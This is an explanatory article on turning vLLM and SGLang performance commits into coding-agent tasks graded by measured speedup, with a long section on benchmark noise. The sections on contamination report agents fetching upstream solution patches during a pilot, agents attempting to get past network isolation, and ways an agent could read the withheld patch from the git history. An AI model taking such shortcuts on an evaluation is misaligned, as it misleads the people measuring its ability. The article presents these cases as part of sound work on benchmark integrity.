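# Performance commits from LLM inference servers as coding-agent tasks graded by measured speedup

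## What an inference server does and what a performance commit changes

An inference server, or inference engine, is a program that loads a large language model onto graphics processors (GPUs) and answers many users' requests at once. Anyone who offers a chatbot or sells access to a model runs one, and a faster server needs fewer GPUs to serve the same number of users. Two of the main ones, vLLM and SGLang, are open source and have separate codebases. vLLM began at the University of California, Berkeley, and serves hundreds of models on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and others, according to PyTorch's *vLLM* page.

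Both projects develop in public. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) searched their combined history of more than 23,000 commits for changes that had made serving faster. Such a change can become a task for a coding agent. The evaluator restores the code to its state just before the change, asks the agent to remove the same bottleneck, and times the result.

### The path of one request

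Gordic's *Inside vLLM* follows a request through vLLM's code as of August 2025. The server first tokenizes the prompt, splitting its text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads as numbers. The request then joins a waiting queue. In each successive step, a scheduler selects requests, the GPU runs the model once for all of them, and the server adds the new tokens to the right requests and returns any finished answers.

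A request starts with prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first output token. Prefill usually takes a single step, though vLLM can spread a very long prompt over several steps to avoid delaying other requests. The model then generates the remaining tokens in decode steps, each of which takes in only the newest token and produces the next one. A 500-token answer therefore takes one prefill and 499 decode steps.

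Decode can get by with the newest token because of the KV cache. Inside the model, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it, and for this it computes two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, in every layer. These do not change as the text grows, so the server keeps them in GPU memory and spares itself the recomputation. vLLM hands out this memory in blocks of 16 tokens, so that a 17-token prompt takes two blocks. In each layer a block occupies

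2 × 16 × (number of key-value heads) × (head size) × (bytes per number).

With 8 key-value heads of size 128 and two bytes per number, a cache block for 16 tokens takes up 65,536 bytes in each layer. A model with 32 such layers needs about 2 megabytes for every 16 tokens, or about a gigabyte for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. When the blocks run out, the scheduler leaves new requests in the queue or evicts a low-priority request and recomputes its cache later. Memory therefore limits how many users the server can handle at once.

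Requests that share a step form a batch. vLLM joins their tokens into one sequence and masks it so that each token attends only to text from its own request. Requests can join or leave the batch between steps, which is called continuous batching, so no request has to wait for the longest answer in the batch to finish.

The GPU does the heavy arithmetic, but it works on instructions from the CPU, the computer's ordinary processor. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* points out that each instruction to start a piece of GPU work, called a kernel launch, takes a fixed time however small the work is. One pass through a model involves a great many small pieces. CUDA graphs, a feature of Nvidia's CUDA programming platform, reduce this overhead by recording a whole sequence of GPU operations so that it can be replayed. vLLM records graphs at startup for a range of batch sizes and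 replays them during service, so the CPU no longer issues the operations one by one. The Python code surrounding those operations runs once, during recording, and is skipped in replays.

### Latency, throughput and speedup

Suppose a user sends a request at time t₀, receives the first output token at t₁, and receives the last of n tokens at tₙ. Two measures describe that user's wait:

- Time to first token: TTFT = t₁ − t₀
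- Time per output token: TPOT = (tₙ − t₁) ÷ (n − 1)

A request's total latency is TTFT + (n − 1) × TPOT. TTFT covers queueing and prefill, and TPOT reflects the decode steps.

Throughput belongs to the server as a whole. It is the number of output tokens for all users together, divided by the time they took. (Some benchmarks count requests, or include the prompt tokens.) Speedup compares two versions of the code on the same work:

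speedup = old time ÷ new time = new throughput ÷ old throughput.

A job whose runtime falls from 10 seconds to 8 has a speedup of 1.25. The new code takes 20% less time and does 25% more work per second, so a pull request with only "20% faster" in its description can be ambiguous.

Throughput and latency often conflict, and the reason lies in how a GPU spends a decode step. Most of the time goes on reading from memory. The GPU has to read the model's weights once per step, however many requests share the step, and it has to read each request's own KV cache as well:

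step time ≈ (weights + batch size × cache per request) ÷ memory bandwidth.

*Inference Arithmetic* calculates this for a model with 69.3 gigabytes of weights, 64 requests whose caches total 16.1 gigabytes, and a bandwidth of 6.7 terabytes per second. The step takes 12.75 milliseconds and produces 64 tokens, or about 5,000 per second. For a single request, the same formula gives a step of 10.4 milliseconds that produces one token, or 96 per second. Batching 64 requests raises throughput about 52-fold, but each user waits 23% longer for every token.

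The wait for the first token can grow even more. In the same example one prefill takes 36.6 milliseconds, so if 64 prompts arrive together and the server handles them in turn, the last user waits 2.3 seconds for a first token that would have come almost at once on an idle machine. These figures are upper limits on performance. According to the same account, real systems reach 20 to 50% of the theoretical peak throughput, and much of the loss comes from software overhead, poor scheduling and imperfect kernels, all of which engineers can work on.

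Measured figures show the same conflict more sharply. The documentation for vLLM's *Performance Dashboard*, which tracks the project's speed, includes a sample run of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Going from 12 simultaneous requests to 32 raises output from 186 to 307 tokens per second, while each request's share falls from 15.5 tokens per second to 9.6. Operators commonly set the longest TTFT and TPOT they will tolerate, then look for the largest number of simultaneous requests that stays within both limits. An improvement to the code may then shorten the wait for the same number of users or allow more users with the same wait, and a benchmark that records only one of these can miss it.

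### What commit 98f47f2a changed

A commit is a recorded change to a codebase, with a message, a date and an identifier. In vLLM and SGLang, most commits enter through a pull request, a public proposal in which the author explains the change and other engineers discuss it. A performance commit is one meant to make the server faster or cheaper to run. When the goal is speed, the author often posts the benchmark command and the figures from before and after the change.

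vLLM's commit 98f47f2a, dated 28 November 2024, is a small and clear case. vLLM was then building a new version of its engine, V1, and vLLM's announcement of V1 lists "piecewise CUDA graphs" among the new features. The server records the model in pieces and leaves the attention operation between them unrecorded. That operation runs as ordinary Python at every layer of every step, and any CPU work inside it counts again each time.

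The work in question was reshaping. Before calling FlashAttention, a fast GPU implementation of attention, the code relabeled the dimensions of three arrays of numbers (tensors): the queries, the keys and the values. Reshaping of this sort moves no data and starts no GPU work, yet the CPU still has to process the instruction. The commit moved the three reshapes out of the attention operation into the recorded part, and did the same with a fourth on the way out. In outline:

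```
before:  attention operation (runs in Python every step):
             reshape queries, keys, values
             run FlashAttention
             reshape output

after:   reshape queries, keys, values   (skipped on replay)
         attention operation:
             run FlashAttention
         reshape output                  (skipped on replay)
```

The change edits 17 lines in one file, and the GPU does the same arithmetic as before. Eleven days later, another commit removed more operations of this type from the same file, and its author left a comment that these operations are "surprisingly slow" even when they involve no GPU work.

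The speedup from such a change depends on how long the rest of the step takes. The benchmark for this commit uses OPT-125M, a tiny model whose weights fill about 250 megabytes. A GPU with the bandwidth in the earlier example would read them in 0.04 milliseconds. The model has 12 layers, so the commit removes 48 reshapes from each step. If each reshape took the CPU two microseconds (an invented figure), the commit would save about 0.1 milliseconds per step, more than the GPU needs to read the whole model. A 69-gigabyte model has more layers and so more reshapes, but its steps last over 10 milliseconds, so the same change would probably give a much smaller speedup. In general, removing work that takes up a fraction f of the total time gives a speedup of at most 1 ÷ (1 − f), which is about 1.11 when f is 10%.

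### From a commit to a task

Coding agents take these tests. An agent is a language model that edits and runs code by itself, and the scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the output, and the model proposes the next action. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of general software optimization, used a scaffold with a file editor and a command line, and allowed three hours per task. Nangia and colleagues allowed two hours and compared several scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

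A task made from a performance commit has five parts.

| Part | What it is | In the task from 98f47f2a |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline repository | The code as it stood just before the commit | vLLM one commit earlier |
| Bottleneck description | A short text on what is slow, meant to leave out the fix | Too much CPU overhead in the FlashAttention operation |
| Benchmark command | The program that produces the timing | vLLM's own latency script, run with OPT-125M |
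| Reference patch | The engineers' solution, withheld from the agent | The 17 edited lines |
| Grader | The procedure that measures and judges the agent's patch | Timing on an Nvidia H100 GPU against the baseline and the reference, then an accuracy check |

In ISO-Bench, the agent receives the first three parts. The instructions also require the agent to keep outputs identical and avoid tuning the code to specific inputs. GSO gives the agent a performance test that specifies what to speed up. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) hides the grader's tests from the agent, and it admits a task only if the unchanged code fails the grader (the no-op control) and the engineers' own solution passes (the reference control).

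For commit 98f47f2a, Nangia and colleagues print a patch from an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and report that it raised throughput by 21.09%. The patch uses the same optimization as the engineers' commit. It also reproduces an engineer's comment word for word, signed with his name, which suggests that the model remembered the published commit or the agent found it, rather than identifying the bottleneck independently.

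Most tests of coding agents are pass/fail, but a measured speedup also shows how much an agent improved the code. Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds, the engineers' reference patch takes 8, and three agents submit correct patches that take 9.9, 8.1 and 6 seconds. All three pass a correctness test, but their speedups of 1.01, 1.23 and 1.67 show that the first agent achieved almost nothing, the second nearly matched the engineers, and the third clearly beat them. Shetty and colleagues stress that the scale has no upper limit, since an agent may find a bottleneck the engineers overlooked. They also argue that a timing test specifies the goal more exactly than the bug reports used to build other benchmarks, which can be vague about what counts as a fix.

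They also argue that high speedups are some evidence of real ability, because an agent that substantially outperforms the human patch cannot simply have memorized it. That seems right, but the argument doesn't apply to a patch that only matches the reference, as the patch for 98f47f2a does. A server can also become faster by computing the wrong thing, so every benchmark of this family includes a pass/fail test for correctness. Each benchmark has its own way of turning the timings into a score.

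Benchmarks that grade models on measured speedup are recent. KernelBench, by Ouyang and colleagues, appeared in the proceedings of a machine-learning conference in July 2025. It tests models on writing fast GPU kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, for 250 workloads, and counts the solutions that are both correct and more than a chosen number of times faster than the standard version. Benchmarks based on whole repositories also appeared in 2025. SWE-Perf (July) built tasks from pull requests that had improved performance, GSO drew 102 tasks from 10 codebases and made the human commit the target, and SWE-fficiency (November) applied a similar method to a wider set of Python libraries. None of these focused on GPU serving. ISO-Bench (February 2026) was the first of these benchmarks to take its tasks from inference servers, with 39 from vLLM and 15 from SGLang. SWE-Serve, by Williams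 and colleagues (September 2026), has 53 tasks from SGLang, but most require new features or correct behavior, and only three have a speed requirement.

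## Choosing commits and writing them up as tasks

vLLM and SGLang had 23,655 commits between them when Nangia and colleagues searched them for ISO-Bench, and 54 of those became tasks. That is about one in 440. Most of the others had nothing to do with speed, but some did, and the way they dropped out determines what kind of engineering the benchmark covers.

### How ISO-Bench got from 23,655 commits to 54

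Nangia and colleagues read 100 sample commits from each repository and picked ten search strings: *optim*, *perf*, *speed*, *latency*, *throughput*, *memory*, *cache*, *kernel*, *fusion* and *batch*. They searched commit messages and diffs for these strings, then kept only commits that touched fewer than ten files. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each remaining commit's message and up to 20,000 characters of its diff, and classified the commit as a GPU inference optimization or as something else, such as a bug fix or a documentation change. People reviewed the commits that were left.

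| Step | vLLM | SGLang | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commits | 15,234 | 8,421 | |
| Keyword search | 892 | 547 | Speedups described in other words |
| Fewer than ten files | 341 | 312 | Redesigns that span the codebase |
| Classification by GPT-5-mini | 186 | 201 | Bug fixes, code reorganization, documentation, and any optimization the model misjudged |
| Manual review | 39 | 15 | False positives, results that reviewers could not reproduce, multi-GPU work, very old commits, commits without a usable software image |

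Only about 6% of commits passed the keyword search. Words like *cache* and *batch* are common in inference server code, so the match was probably stricter than the description suggests. The search might have missed commits whose authors named only the technique, such as "overlap sampling with the next step".

The ten-file limit matters more. It removed 551 of vLLM's 892 candidates and 235 of SGLang's 547. Nangia and colleagues reasonably argue that larger commits are usually system-wide changes and make poor isolated tasks, but they acknowledge that the limit favors local edits over new designs for scheduling, memory management or caching. For example, several tasks come from small commits, such as 98f47f2a, that reduced overhead in vLLM's V1 engine after it was built. Building V1 was a far larger piece of performance work, but a ten-file limit would exclude it.

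Nangia and colleagues give no error rate for the classifier, and the distinction it had to make is not sharp. Commit 6dd94dbe, the source of one of the vLLM tasks, edits five lines to undo a slowdown caused by an earlier pull request, so it is both a performance improvement and a bug fix.

Manual review then discarded 147 of the 186 vLLM candidates and 186 of the 201 from SGLang. The reviewers read each pull request to confirm that the optimization was real and reproducible, noted the speedup its author claimed, and wrote the task description. They also excluded anything that needed several GPUs. The published count doesn't separate these reasons, so readers can't tell how many speedups failed to reproduce and how many needed more hardware. At least one multi-GPU task also remains in the benchmark. The command for the task from commit 310aca88 splits a 70-billion-parameter model across four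 GPUs, but each ISO-Bench container has a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights alone take 140 gigabytes.

The pull request also supplies the benchmark command, along with the model, batch size and request rate. This is an advantage of working from public commits, because the engineers have already chosen a workload on which they expected the change to matter. But someone has to check that the command runs the changed code. Commit fc542144, another of the vLLM tasks, speeds up guided decoding, a feature that forces an answer into a fixed format such as JSON. Its benchmark command sends 100 prompts to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but has no option that turns guided decoding on. If the script does what it appears to do, the changed line never runs, the engineers' patch produces no speedup, and an agent that submitted an empty patch would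 tie with them.

### Measuring the speedup before accepting the commit

GSO's pipeline would probably have caught that case. Shetty and colleagues also use a language model to pick out likely performance commits, then collect the linked issues, the pull request and the public functions that reach the changed code. A language model then writes performance tests, and the pipeline runs each test on the code before and after the commit. The pipeline keeps a commit only if it makes the code significantly faster on several tests. The tests also check correctness by comparing the two versions' outputs. One such test has llama.cpp, a program for running language models, use a 7-billion-parameter model to answer prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. A final manual review removed weak tests and results that could not be reproduced, leaving 102 tasks.

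GSO selects commits by measured speedup, while ISO-Bench starts from the commit author's claim and relies on reviewers to verify it. The weakness of GSO's approach is that a language model guesses the workload, so a test can show a large gain on inputs that no user of the library would send. A command from a pull request at least reflects what one engineer cared about. Running old commits is also much easier for ordinary libraries than for inference servers. GSO's tasks ran on a cloud machine with 64 virtual CPUs. Doing the same for vLLM would require rebuilding hundreds of old versions with their matching GPU software and starting a server on each. Nangia and colleagues' published code includes a step in which a language model writes performance tests, but their evaluation uses the engineers' own commands.

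The two benchmarks also differ in the code changes they require. About 60% of GSO's tasks need changes outside Python, and the human commits average 108 lines. The serving commits mentioned so far are smaller, and most are pure Python.

### SWE-Serve's route through release notes and roadmaps

Williams and colleagues, at Nvidia and the University of California, Berkeley, collected candidates for SWE-Serve from SGLang's release notes, its roadmap issues, and four pull requests that its maintainers nominated. They did not search the commit history. This produced 786 records of work merged since December 2025. Screening cut them to 203 source candidates, 101 of which came from the roadmap issues. For some of the pull requests found in release notes, the screen required the author to have written at least three of SGLang's 500 most recent merged pull requests and reviewed at least three.

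After merging duplicates, Williams and colleagues built 156 executable candidates, counting revised versions, and admitted 53. Sixteen of the 53 combine two to six related changes, because one piece of work is often split across several pull requests. As a result, the reference patches are large. The median patch changes 553 lines in seven files, and the largest touches 35 files, far above ISO-Bench's limit.

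Most of SWE-Serve is feature and correctness work: support for new models, new decoding methods, repairs to caching, and conversions between request formats. Only three tasks have a speed requirement, all from a family of eight called "kernels, quantization, and performance". One speeds up a matrix multiplication for a DeepSeek model, one shortens the wait for the first token by making a tokenizer faster, and one concerns a GPU kernel that writes to the KV cache. An agent can pass the other five in that family without any measured improvement in speed. Both benchmarks therefore lack broad changes judged by speedup, ISO-Bench because of its file limit and SWE-Serve because it hardly grades speed.

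Williams and colleagues rejected 28 candidates because agents solved them too often, and an early rule removed another 13 that no agent had solved. A pass rate on the remaining tasks partly reflects those choices about difficulty, so it does not measure the share of SGLang's engineering that an agent could do. Other candidates were rejected for practical reasons. Fourteen needed hardware outside the benchmark's standard machines, and another 14 had accepted solutions that could not run faithfully in the test environment.

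### The no-op control and the reference control

SWE-Serve is most useful to builders of performance tasks for how it checks each task before use. Each task has fail-to-pass tests, which cover behavior the baseline lacks, and pass-to-pass tests, which cover existing behavior that must be kept. In the no-op control, the unchanged code must fail every fail-to-pass test and pass every pass-to-pass test. In the second control, the reference patch must pass all the tests. For performance tasks, Williams and colleagues repeated both controls on different H100 machines because timings vary between machines.

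The controls can also be used to check a speedup threshold. Suppose a task requires a 5% improvement. If the unchanged code sometimes reaches 5%, the threshold is within the noise, and an agent can pass by luck. If the engineers' patch sometimes misses 5%, the threshold is too strict or the benchmark command does not run the changed code, as seems to be the case with fc542144. ISO-Bench's code already runs each benchmark on the baseline, the human commit and the agent's patch, so it collects the timings needed for both controls.

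Passing both controls shows only that the grader handles two patches properly, and agents will write others. Williams and colleagues therefore had agents attempt every task, then checked the results for shortcuts that the tests accepted and sound solutions that they rejected. In one review, 27 of 54 candidates needed changes to the grader, even though the project's builders were unusually careful. For 22 of the 27, the changes were to the scoring tests themselves. Nine tasks that no agent had passed got an additional inspection, since a broken test and a hard task look the same in a results table. Agents later solved four of the nine.

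### Describing the bottleneck without giving away the fix

An agent needs to be told what is slow, and the natural source is the pull request, but it usually explains the solution too. The pull request for commit fc542144, for example, explains both. At each decode step, the server sends the GPU a mask of the tokens that the output format forbids. The CPU waited for that copy to finish before queuing more GPU work. The author had a profiler trace that showed the wait, and fixed it with a four-line change that made the copy non-blocking.

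Someone writing this up as a task has to decide how much of the solution to reveal. The wordings below are invented, and each reveals more than the one above it.

| What the agent learns | Possible wording | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| The workload | "Make this benchmark faster." | Profile the server, find the wait, devise a fix, write it |
| The symptom | "Decoding slows down when guided decoding is on." | Find the wait, devise a fix, write it |
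| The cause | "The CPU waits while the server copies the token mask to the GPU." | Devise a fix, write it |
| The fix | "Copy the token mask without blocking." | Write it |

With a change this small, almost all of the engineering is diagnosis, so a description that names the cause leaves the agent little to do. A reasonable rule is to include only what a user of the server could have reported before anyone had looked at the code: the model, the workload, the feature in use and the disappointing measurement. Someone who has not seen the patch can then try to guess the fix from the description, which needs another edit if they get it right straight away.

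ISO-Bench's reviewers were told to explain the bottleneck without revealing the approach, but it is less clear whether they succeeded. Nangia and colleagues print short specifications for four tasks on which they discuss an agent's attempt. One just names a file to optimize, and the specification for 98f47f2a names the operation and the kind of overhead. The other two contain the solution. One asks for a text parser to be made faster "by replacing regex with string operations" (regex is a general pattern-matching tool, and slower), and the other explains when the server should mark cached blocks as computed. If the agents saw these sentences as printed, they didn't have to work out the approach to those two tasks themselves. The agent still failed both. Its parser followed the stated plan but broke on elementary Python errors.

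On the project's website, Nangia and colleagues attribute the task descriptions to GitHub issues, but in the paper they say reviewers wrote them from the pull request discussion. A reviewer who has just read the patch can easily give away the fix, which isn't a risk with an issue written before the fix existed. The dataset's description also says that agents "independently discover" an improvement, which is hard to reconcile with a prompt that describes the bottleneck.

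The code itself can also point to the answer. In the baseline for commit b55ed6ef, another vLLM task, an engineer left a comment directly above the slow lines asking for someone to optimize the copying of a particular array, which is what the commit does. A builder could delete the comment, but the task would then no longer test the agent on the original code.

ISO-Bench draws as one of its main conclusions that agents usually understand the problem but fail to carry out the solution, because they edited the right part of the code much more often than they produced a competitive speedup. One agent, built on GPT-5, found the right area in 34 of the 39 vLLM tasks. But the prompt described the bottleneck, so this is weak evidence that the agent could have found the area from a slow benchmark alone. GSO gives agents a performance test but no diagnosis, and Shetty and colleagues list misdiagnosed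 bottlenecks among the main causes of failure.

Shetty and colleagues also tested the opposite extreme by giving the agent the design. They showed o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, the engineers' diff and had it write plans that described the strategy and the changes to each file. Agents running on the same model then attempted the tasks with those plans. On a single attempt, they reached at least 95% of the engineers' performance on only 5.7% of tasks. Writing low-level code was hard for o4-mini even with a plan. o4-mini is far weaker than the agents of late 2026, and a good description could help much more when a model can write such code reliably.

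A builder can also leave the bottleneck out of the task description. *InferenceBench*, by Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko (2026), gives an agent a model, one H100 GPU and two hours to set up the fastest server it can. Across 15 agent configurations, the best result was 8.08 times the speed of a naive PyTorch program, compared with 4.05 times for vLLM with its default settings. A simple automated search over server settings reached 11.53 times in the same two hours. The agent has to do all the diagnosis itself, but it can achieve a large speedup by choosing good settings for an existing engine, without improving the engine's code. Tasks made from commits avoid that because they fix the workload and require a patch.

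### When the answer is already public

The reference patches in ISO-Bench and SWE-Serve are all on GitHub, so a model may have read them during training, or an agent may download them during the test.

Memory is the harder of these to rule out. Nangia and colleagues list it as a limitation and suggest using only commits newer than the model's training data, rewriting the patches, or drawing on private repositories. The first works only until the next generation of models is trained. SWE-Serve takes only changes merged since December 2025, but several of the models it tested came out in the summer of 2026, and Williams and colleagues accept that some may have been trained on the SGLang code. They also put a canary, a fixed, meaningless string, into every task file. Companies that assemble training data can search for the string and leave those files out, and a model that reproduces it has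 evidently been trained on them. The original pull requests on GitHub don't contain the string, so companies can't use it to filter them out.

Downloading the answer is easier to observe, and Williams and colleagues measured it in a pilot with the network left open. They ran three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, once through all 53 tasks at each of three reasoning-effort settings, which control how much a model thinks before it acts. They counted a retrieval as confirmed only if the recorded output contained the task's own pull request or a current SGLang file that the reference patch had modified.

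| Confirmed retrieval, share of tasks | Sol | Terra | Luna | At least one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xhigh effort | 13.2% | 17.0% | 15.1% | 32.1% |
| high effort | 15.1% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 15.1% |
| medium effort | 3.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

At the xhigh setting, at least one model obtained upstream solution material on 17 of the 53 tasks. The rate for any single model was about half that, though these per-model rates are rough because there was only one run per setting. Retrieval generally rose with effort, so it is a bigger problem when testing agents at their strongest. It is unclear from the pilot how much the material helped, since an agent might open an upstream file to check an interface and still write its own patch. But the strict definition may miss copies that reached the agent by other routes, such as a blog post or a fork of the repository.

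Williams and colleagues restricted network access for all runs after the pilot. Agents could reach only Hugging Face, which hosts the model weights that serving tasks need, and the connection to the language model ran separately. They then audited every run and found some attempts to get past the isolation, but it blocked all of them and no results had to be discarded.

Even without network access, an agent may be able to find the engineers' patch in the task's Git repository, which can contain commits made after the baseline. ISO-Bench gives each agent a Git worktree, a separate working copy that normally shares its stored history with the original repository. Unless the builder deletes the later commits, the agent can list them and read the patch.

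ISO-Bench also left the network open during its runs so that agents could download model weights and software packages, and it logged the traffic. One of those runs produced the patch for 98f47f2a that contains the engineer's signed comment. The log might show whether the agent fetched the commit. If it didn't, and the commit was not on the disk either, the model must have memorized it during training.

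## Measuring latency and throughput despite noise

A grader that runs the same inference server twice on the same requests gets two different timings. If a patch makes the server 3% faster, but two runs of identical code can differ by 5%, one run of each version is not enough to show that the patch helped.

The usual measure of this noise is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of repeated runs divided by their mean. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM on small Nvidia desktop machines, launching the server afresh three times for each of 282 combinations of model, setup and load. The CV of throughput was 0.38% for the median combination and 10.2% for the worst. Seven combinations exceeded 5%, and in each of them two launches agreed within 0.4% while the third differed by 9 to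 19%. A grader that measured only the outlying launch would have attributed that difference to the code.

### Where the variation comes from

Start-up is the most obvious source of noise. A new server compiles GPU code and records CUDA graphs, and some of this work waits until the first request arrives. In *Inference-Perf Validation*, an investigation at Nvidia, Chen (2026) found that the first request to one fresh deployment took about 42 seconds for eight tokens, while later requests were fast. Graders therefore send warm-up requests and discard the timings. Some differences between launches remain after the warm-up. For example, vLLM sets the size of its KV cache at each launch based on the free memory it measures, and compilation can turn out differently. Bhimani and colleagues restarted the server for every repeat so that their figures would include these effects.

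Heat is another commonly suspected cause of slow runs, because a GPU lowers its clock speed to stay within its power and temperature limits. Clock speed, temperature and power are worth logging to check whether heat is the cause. The slower launches that Bhimani and colleagues examined drew less power and ran no hotter, which suggests another cause.

Load-testing programs often space requests at random, so two runs with the same average rate are busy at different times. This probably affects latency much more than throughput. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) doubled the irregularity of the gaps between requests, and the cost per token, which moves inversely with throughput, changed by less than 1%.

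The amount of work can change too. A model that picks its words partly at random writes answers of different lengths each time. Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, measured 6,767 tokens per second with randomness off and 5,573 at a temperature of 0.7, a common randomness setting. They attribute the gap to the extra computation for random choices, though different answer lengths may have contributed. They also gave two benchmarking tools the same public dataset and set each to send 3,000 requests. One sent 702,412 input tokens and the other 1,052,100, so the dataset's name alone does not specify the workload.

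If a server uses prefix caching, a second run of the same benchmark prompts on that server may look faster even though the code hasn't changed. The server keeps the KV cache of earlier prompts and skips part of the prefill for any new prompt that begins the same way. In Patil's test of prompts with shared beginnings, this cut the cost per token by 20 to 22% at high load.

Scheduling turns small timing differences into larger ones. A request that arrives a millisecond late can end up in the next batch, which changes the make-up of later batches. On a shared machine, other programs also compete for the CPU, memory and network. This is a particular problem for tasks like the one from commit 98f47f2a, where the whole gain comes from saving CPU time.

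Controlling several of these sources together greatly reduces the variation between runs. In *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026) tested three models on vLLM and calculated the CV of the median TTFT over repeated runs. It averaged 15.2% when they ran tests concurrently, 8.3% when they ran them one after another with pauses, and 2.2% under their final procedure, which restarts the server for each prompt length and warms up every run for 30 seconds. They added the controls cumulatively and didn't log clock speeds or scheduler events, so the experiment can't show which control reduced the variation most.

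### Why the 99th-percentile TTFT is so unstable

The 99th percentile (p99) of TTFT is the wait that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed. In a run of 500 requests, it depends on about five of them. Throughput depends on every token in the run, so one request that waits an extra second hardly affects it as long as the GPU stays busy with other requests.

Statistics gives a rough size for the difference. For N independent waits, the standard error of the p-th quantile q is approximately

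√(p × (1 − p) ÷ N) ÷ f(q),

where f(q) is the density of waits around q. Few requests have waits near the 99th percentile, so f(q) is small and the error is large. If waits followed an exponential distribution, the relative error would be 1 ÷ √N for the mean and about 2.2 ÷ √N for p99. With 500 requests that is 4.5% against 9.7%. Real waits are worse than this, since a single stall can delay dozens of requests at once and they no longer count as independent.

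Queueing adds to the problem when the server is nearly full. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is proportional to ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy, so going from 90% to 92% busy lengthens the wait by 28%. Patil's repeated runs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100 show the effect. Throughput varied by at most 0.31% at every request rate, but even the median TTFT became unstable once the server approached its limit.

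| Requests per second | Mean throughput, tokens per second | CV of median TTFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 2,502 | 0.22% |
| 50 | 7,577 | 8.73% |
| 100 | 7,420 | 3.24% |

Patil kept one server running throughout, so these figures leave out the variation between launches.

### Nvidia's investigation of a fluctuating TTFT

Chen's June 2026 investigation began with a test that healthy machines were failing. The test served Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a machine with eight H100s. Each GPU ran its own copy of vLLM, called a worker, and a router distributed requests among them. A load generator kept 2,048 requests in flight, or 256 per GPU. To pass, the system had to produce at least 50,000 tokens per second with a p99 TTFT of at most one second. A cluster that had passed two days earlier now failed intermittently, with p99 TTFT ranging from 664 milliseconds to 45 seconds.

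In one bad run, seven of the eight workers were each running 16 to 366 requests, and their GPUs drew 520 to 700 watts. The eighth had 1,022 requests running and 151 waiting, but its GPU was mostly idle and drew only about 130 watts. The router sent requests to the workers in rotation, so the stalled worker kept receiving an eighth of the traffic and its queue kept growing.

Chen then ruled out the obvious causes. The stalled GPU ran at full clock speed with no hardware errors, and the problem affected a different GPU in another run. The machine's 192 virtual CPUs were almost idle, which eliminated an early theory that the load generator was taking CPU time from the workers. After the GPU driver was restarted, one run passed and one failed.

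Some attempted fixes made things worse. Chen moved the load generator to a separate machine with four virtual CPUs, where it could keep only about 446 requests in flight. Chen also tried a router that preferentially sends requests to workers with a matching prefix cache. The artificial test prompts were so alike that the router concentrated them on one worker, and one of the two runs had a p99 TTFT of 13.9 seconds.

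The severe stalls were gone the next morning and returned that afternoon.

| Test, all with 2,048 requests in flight | Passed | Throughput, tokens per second | p99 TTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, original settings | 6 of 6 | 108,739 to 127,036 | 0.66 to 0.97 s |
| Afternoon, original settings | 2 of 3 | 84,049 to 123,043 | 0.73 to 4.2 s |
| Afternoon, fixed inputs and a two-second limit | 4 of 6 | 48,920 to 124,479 | 0.60 to 30.7 s |

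Even the six good runs from the morning have a coefficient of variation of about 5% for throughput and 16% for p99 TTFT. The afternoon runs are much noisier. If a grader had used the slowest run with the original settings as the baseline and the fastest as the patched result, it would have measured a speedup of 1.46 for identical code.

Chen never found what triggers the stall. The leading guess is a single overloaded thread inside the worker, which measurements of the whole machine would not reveal. Two other faults, both on another cluster, had clear causes. Mismatched software versions crashed the router's front end, and an update fixed that. A readiness check timed out after 30 seconds, so it kept cancelling the first request, which took 42 seconds. Chen raised the limit to 120 seconds.

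Chen also changed the test itself, fixing the random seed, prompt lengths and temperature, and raising the TTFT limit to two seconds because healthy runs had reached 1.67 seconds. These changes prevent false alarms but not stalls. Halving the load to 1,024 concurrent requests reduced TTFT to 292–533 milliseconds, and Chen recommends testing at that load, with throughput as the main criterion.

Stalls also affect how a grader should summarize repeated runs. Suppose one run in three is bad, independently of the others. Five runs then include at least one bad run 87% of the time, which distorts their mean. The median is bad only if at least three runs are bad, which happens 21% of the time. But bad runs seem to cluster by time of day, so five runs in quick succession may all be bad.

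### When the load generator is the bottleneck

The program that sends the requests usually also times them, and it can be slower than the server. Chandrasekar and Kramberger of Google examined this problem in a May 2026 paper. Many tools, including vLLM's own serving benchmark, run as a single Python process, in which one CPU core has to send every request and handle every returned token. Such a tool records a token's time when it processes the token, which may be well after the token arrived, so the reported server latency includes the tool's own delay.

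They model the tool as a queue. If λ tokens arrive per second and the tool can process μ per second, it is busy for a fraction ρ = λ ÷ μ of the time. The average wait before it handles a token is

W = λ × E[S²] ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ)),

where S is the processing time per token and E[S²] is the average of its square. Suppose S is always 20 microseconds (an invented figure), so the tool can handle 50,000 tokens per second. At 40,000 tokens per second the added wait is 40 microseconds, and at 49,500 it is about a millisecond. At 60,000 the backlog grows by 10,000 tokens every second, and after a minute the tool is 12 seconds behind. Splitting the work over k processes divides each one's load by k.

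To measure the error, Chandrasekar and Kramberger replaced the server with a simulator that returns tokens with almost no delay, so nearly all the recorded latency came from the benchmarking tool. The target was 1,000 requests per second with 200 output tokens each. vLLM's benchmark reached 146 requests per second, and InferenceX, another single-process tool, reached 443. The single-process tools added 8 milliseconds to 58 seconds of latency. Inference Perf, the multi-process tool that the paper presents, reached the full rate and added 0.63 milliseconds.

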